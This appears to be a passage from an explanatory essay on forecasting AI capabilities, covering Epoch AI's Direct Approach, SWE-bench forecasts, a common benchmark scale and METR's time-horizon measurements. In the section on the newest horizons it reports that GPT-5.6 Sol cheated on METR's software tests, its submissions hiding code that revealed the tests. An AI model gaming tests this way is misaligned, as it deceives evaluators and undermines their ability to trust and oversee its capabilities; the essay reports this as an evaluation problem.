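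The range is wide because nobody can observe $a$ directly. Ho and colleagues measured how capability rises with compute within three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe, and credited the rest of the improvement in leading models to algorithms. Two families gave yearly compute savings by factors of about 4 and 5, and Llama 3.1 gave a factor of 20. They were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also assumed that better algorithms save the same factor at every scale, which was not true of the growing networks in the previous section.

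### The Direct Approach

Some forecasts concern events for which there is no benchmark. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) wanted to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Their method, the Direct Approach, replaces the benchmark with a judge who reads a text and has to decide whether a human expert or a model wrote it. If the judge needs more text to decide than a typical scientific paper contains, Barnett and Besiroglu assume that the model is at least as good at science as the people who write such papers.

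The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues supplies the first step, from compute to loss. The second step uses a result from information theory. The loss above the floor, $L - E$, is the average amount of evidence that each token gives an ideal judge who knows both distributions. A judge who starts undecided and stops at 90% confidence needs about

$$k \approx \frac{0.8\,\ln 9}{L - E}$$

tokens. Here $\ln 9$ is the log-odds of 90%, and the factor of 0.8 allows for the one time in ten that the judge stops at the wrong answer. Human judges are slower, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply $k$ by a "slowdown factor".

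Chinchilla's loss is about 0.25 above the floor, so an ideal judge would recognize its text after seven tokens. Epoch AI, where Barnett and Besiroglu worked, polled its staff on how many times more tokens a human judge would need, and the median answer was 53. A human judge would therefore need fewer than 400 tokens, or a few paragraphs.

In the same poll, the 80% interval for the length a model has to sustain was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint of about 21,000 on a logarithmic scale. Putting the two middle values into the formula gives a required loss 0.0044 above the floor, about 1/55 of Chinchilla's gap. With the compute exponent of 0.154, reaching that loss takes roughly 200 billion times Chinchilla's compute, or $10^{35}$ operations.

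Epoch AI then adjusted the distribution twice. First, it lowered the probability of compute levels that developers had already reached without producing transformative AI. Second, it treated the threshold as an upper limit, because a model might transform science before it could imitate scientists perfectly. It therefore multiplied the number of orders of magnitude between $10^{25}$ operations and the threshold by five sevenths, which by itself would move a threshold of $10^{35}$ to about $10^{32}$.

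The final step adds growth in three things:

- Spending starts at $61 million for the largest training run of 2023 and can rise to between 0.014% and 1.5% of world output.
- Hardware delivers more operations per dollar each year.
- Algorithms improve at a rate based on image recognition, where the compute needed had fallen about 2.5-fold a year, with an allowance for how far language models might differ.

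This produced a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, with a median of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084. As a rough check, if all three kinds of growth together multiplied effective compute by ten each year, going from $10^{25}$ to $10^{32}$ operations would take seven years, or ten years without the five-sevenths adjustment.

The spending assumption is unclear. Epoch AI gives the yearly increase as 146% to 246%, but cites a historical range of 26% to 151%. It may mean that each year's spending is 146% to 246% of the previous year's. Epoch AI also cautions that the model's output is not its overall view of when transformative AI will arrive.

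### Objections to the Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu call the threshold an upper limit because they accept that a model can be competent without resembling a human, as when a program plays Go superbly in a style no human uses. But the slowdown factor weakens the assumption that a model indistinguishable from an expert must be as competent as one. A slowdown of 53 is equivalent to a judge who notices about 2% of the evidence. The less the judge notices, the sooner a model passes and the weaker the evidence that its science is sound, because a paper that reads like real work could still contain an error that only a better judge would find.

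Nobody had measured the slowdown. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it. Until someone runs it, the slowdown has to be guessed, and the guess can change the forecast by decades. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* tested a version of the model with a median of 2033. Changing the slowdown's 80% interval from 6.6–433 to 5–100 moved the median to 2039, and changing it to 2–5 moved the median to 2076.

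The required length of text matters as much. A tenfold increase, such as from one paper to ten, multiplies the required compute by $10^{1/0.154}$, or about 3 million, or by about 45,000 after the five-sevenths adjustment. In the test by Convergence Analysis, a tenfold increase moved the median from 2033 to 2057. That 24-year delay is much longer than the extra compute would take at the initial growth rate, probably because spending growth in the model slows as spending approaches its limit.

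The scaling law is another weak point. It comes from models trained on web text, and the threshold lies 11 orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed the law's underlying data from a published graph and got different constants. Convergence Analysis used these constants in a separate version of the forecast, where the median year moved from 2054 to 2044 and the median compute requirement fell from about $10^{36}$ to $10^{34}$ operations.

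The method has to locate the floor far more precisely than the data allow, and more data of the same kind would not easily solve this. The new fit puts the floor at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, while the threshold is only 0.0044 above it. If the true floor were 0.03 lower, a model that seemed to have reached the threshold would still be 0.034 above the floor, and the judge would need about 2,700 tokens to recognize its text instead of 21,000.

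### Release date as the axis

Developers no longer publish the training compute of most leading models, so some forecasters fit scores against release dates instead of scale. The date serves as a proxy for compute, algorithms and everything else that improved over time. Forecasters then don't need to estimate how fast each of these improves, but they have to assume that their combined effect will continue.

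*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods. Two fit an S-curve directly, against either compute or date. The other four use two steps, with a straight line predicting a general measure of capability instead of loss. That measure is either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two models' answers, or PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

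They tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks by fitting each curve to older models and predicting the scores of the best newer ones. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | Forecast from compute | Forecast from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave better predictions than compute when used with either intermediate measure, but slightly worse ones when used alone. The comparison included few leading models, and some test periods lasted only two months, so it gives little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

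The researchers then applied the Elo method to agents, which are models connected to a program, called a scaffold, that lets them run commands and edit files over many steps. The scaffold's design greatly affects scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% with the researchers' simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast that in January 2026, agents with a simple scaffold would score 54% and the best agents 87%. (Their introduction gives 55% and 85%.) They expected the best agents to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027, and agents with a simple scaffold to reach it in January 2028.

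### How the SWE-bench forecast turned out

The best agents improved a little more slowly than forecast. A comment under tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* put the top score at 75% in August 2025. In November, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, about six points below the 87% forecast for January 2026. A straight line in log-odds from 62.2% at the end of 2024 to that forecast passes 81% in September 2025, so the best agents were two or three months late. The forecast was still good for one made a year ahead, and the score was well within the interval that Pimpale and colleagues gave. Anthropic's score can't be used to check the forecast of 54%, which was for one particular scaffold limited to 50 messages.

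The benchmark itself may explain part of the shortfall. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, an agent that solved all 500 problems in the benchmark properly would score only 84%, below both the 87% forecast and the 90% threshold. Pimpale and colleagues had fitted an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%.

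The real ceiling is harder to determine because some correct solutions may still pass a faulty test. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so they might reproduce the code a test expects from memory. A score near the ceiling could therefore reflect skill or memory, and a forecast of when models will score 90% on this benchmark would not be a forecast of when they can solve 90% of such problems.

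### A common scale for benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models score near zero and later ones near the maximum. Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, joined many benchmarks into one scale, which is the basis of the institute's Capabilities Index. Their model is

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(m_b\,(c - d_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic S-curve, $c$ is a model's capability, $d_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$ and $m_b$ is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted all these numbers together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models tested on both old and new benchmarks link the two.

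The formula contains neither date nor compute, yet the capability of leading models rose along a fairly straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To forecast when a score will reach a threshold $\tau$, one can solve for the capability required:

$$c^* = d_b + \frac{1}{m_b}\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 80% takes 1.39 units, or two and a half years at this rate. With a slope of 3, it takes ten months.

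Ho and colleagues suspect that the estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks is too high, because few models score well on them and the data come from the flat part of the curve. If so, forecasts for those benchmarks would be too late. A single number also does not capture specialization. On SWE-bench Verified, the formula underestimated the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and overestimated that of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

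The yearly rate is uncertain too. A forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, because just afterwards developers began releasing models trained to reason at length. Fitting a line with one break gives a rate of 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after.

The rate of progress may have changed again since then. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If every leading developer doubled its rate, a three-year wait would shrink to 18 months. But the estimate covers only one company, and the evidence includes three internal models that outsiders cannot test.

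All these methods start from scores that are already rising. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks AI can already partly do and badly for tasks it cannot do at all. A 2016 list of AI's important capabilities included neither programming nor mathematics, so nobody could have extrapolated either from it.

For such tasks, Erdil suggests starting from the human brain. He assumes that finding an algorithm as good as the brain's takes at most $10^{45}$ operations, the upper limit on what evolution could have used, and spreads the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between that and the $10^{26}$ to $10^{30}$ already used. A thousandfold increase by 2030 covers three of these 15 to 19 orders, giving a chance of roughly 20%. He halves this because the model may be wrong. The calculation avoids extrapolating scores,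 but its result depends almost entirely on the upper limit and the even spread of probability.

### Long tasks as answers with many parts

For agents, forecasters often predict the length of task a model can complete instead of its benchmark score. METR timed skilled people on software tasks and had models attempt the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Its 80% horizon is defined the same way for an 80% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months.

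A long task resembles an answer in which every part must be right, because one unrecovered mistake can spoil the result. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest version, in which an agent fails at a constant rate $h$ per minute of the time a human would need. Its success rate on a task that takes a human $t$ minutes is then $e^{-ht}$. This is the product formula for all-or-nothing scoring, with minutes in place of parts. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, so an agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time completes two-hour tasks a quarter of the time.

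Under this assumption, the horizon at a success rate of $\tau$ is $\ln(1/\tau)/h$. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is the same for every agent:

$$\frac{\ln(1/0.8)}{\ln(1/0.5)} \approx 0.32$$

If horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon reaches a given length about 6.5 months after the 50% horizon does. The table compares this with horizons METR measured. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from a summary by tdo, and those for Claude Opus 4.5 are METR's originals.

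| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Delay if horizons double every four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant chance of failure | any | | 0.32 | 6.5 months |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 | 9 months |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 10 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 | 14 months |

All three ratios are below 0.32. With a constant chance of failure, Claude Opus 4.5 would have had an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the measured 27. The delays in the last column also assume that both horizons double at the same rate. But from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes. A forecaster who extrapolated only the 50% horizon and applied a fixed ratio would have predicted that the 80% horizon more than doubled too.

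### A failure rate that falls

Ord withdrew the assumption in February 2026 after an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve:

$$\text{success}(t) = e^{-(\lambda t)^k}$$

This is the constant-failure formula when $k = 1$, but when $k$ is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as a task goes on. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model and mostly close to 0.6. Newer models had a lower $\lambda$ but about the same $k$.

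With a $k$ of 0.6, the ratio becomes $0.32^{1/0.6}$, or 0.15, and the delay becomes about 11 months. This is much closer to the measurements for GPT-5, but it still implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Ord had expected that model to have a lower $k$, which would explain the wide gap, but its estimated $k$ was similar to other models'. This puzzled him, and he suggested that the data for any one model may be too noisy.

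METR's method makes noise a plausible explanation. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR fits one logistic curve per model to success against the logarithm of task length. Both horizons come from that curve, so the ratio between them depends only on the curve's slope. A few unexpected failures on short tasks and a few successes on long ones can flatten the curve and move the horizons further apart.

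The failure rate would fall even if agents did not become more careful as they worked, because tasks vary in difficulty. Hard tasks stop most agents early, so the attempts still going after an hour are mostly on easier ones. By contrast, Sinha and colleagues and Raju and Netrapalli found that accuracy fell faster over long tasks than independent errors would predict. Their tasks repeated one simple operation, so there were no easier tasks to dominate the later stages, and an agent writing software can often notice and correct a mistake.

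The choice of curve matters more when a user needs a higher success rate. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic's. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a $k$ of 0.6, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon of about 40 seconds, and a horizon 20 times as long would be about 12 minutes. If horizons double every four months, a 20-fold increase takes 17 months. Very few forecasts made from 50% horizons include this much uncertainty.

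### The newest horizons

By 2026, METR's longest tasks were too short for the best models. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

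The time horizon measured for GPT-5.6 Sol depended more on how the runs were scored than on the number of tasks. METR (2026) found that it varied greatly with how cheating was detected and treated. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it had to pass. The estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, a gap equal to about 18 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR does not consider any of them reliable.

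In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the critic Gary Marcus objects to the 50% standard, arguing that success half the time does not show reliability. He points out that METR's 80% graph has the same general shape but is much lower, and adds that requiring 80% or 95% success would leave METR's existing tasks with more room to distinguish models. This suggestion is useful for forecasting because METR has many tasks around the length of a strong model's 80% horizon, although a 95% horizon would again depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

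METR extended its suite in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. Models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful.

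Forecasts based on work inside companies may give later dates than forecasts based on these tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's graph predict. Four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate. But if the horizon on real work doubled every eight months instead of every four, going from one-hour to 40-hour tasks at 80% success would take three and a half years instead of 21 months.
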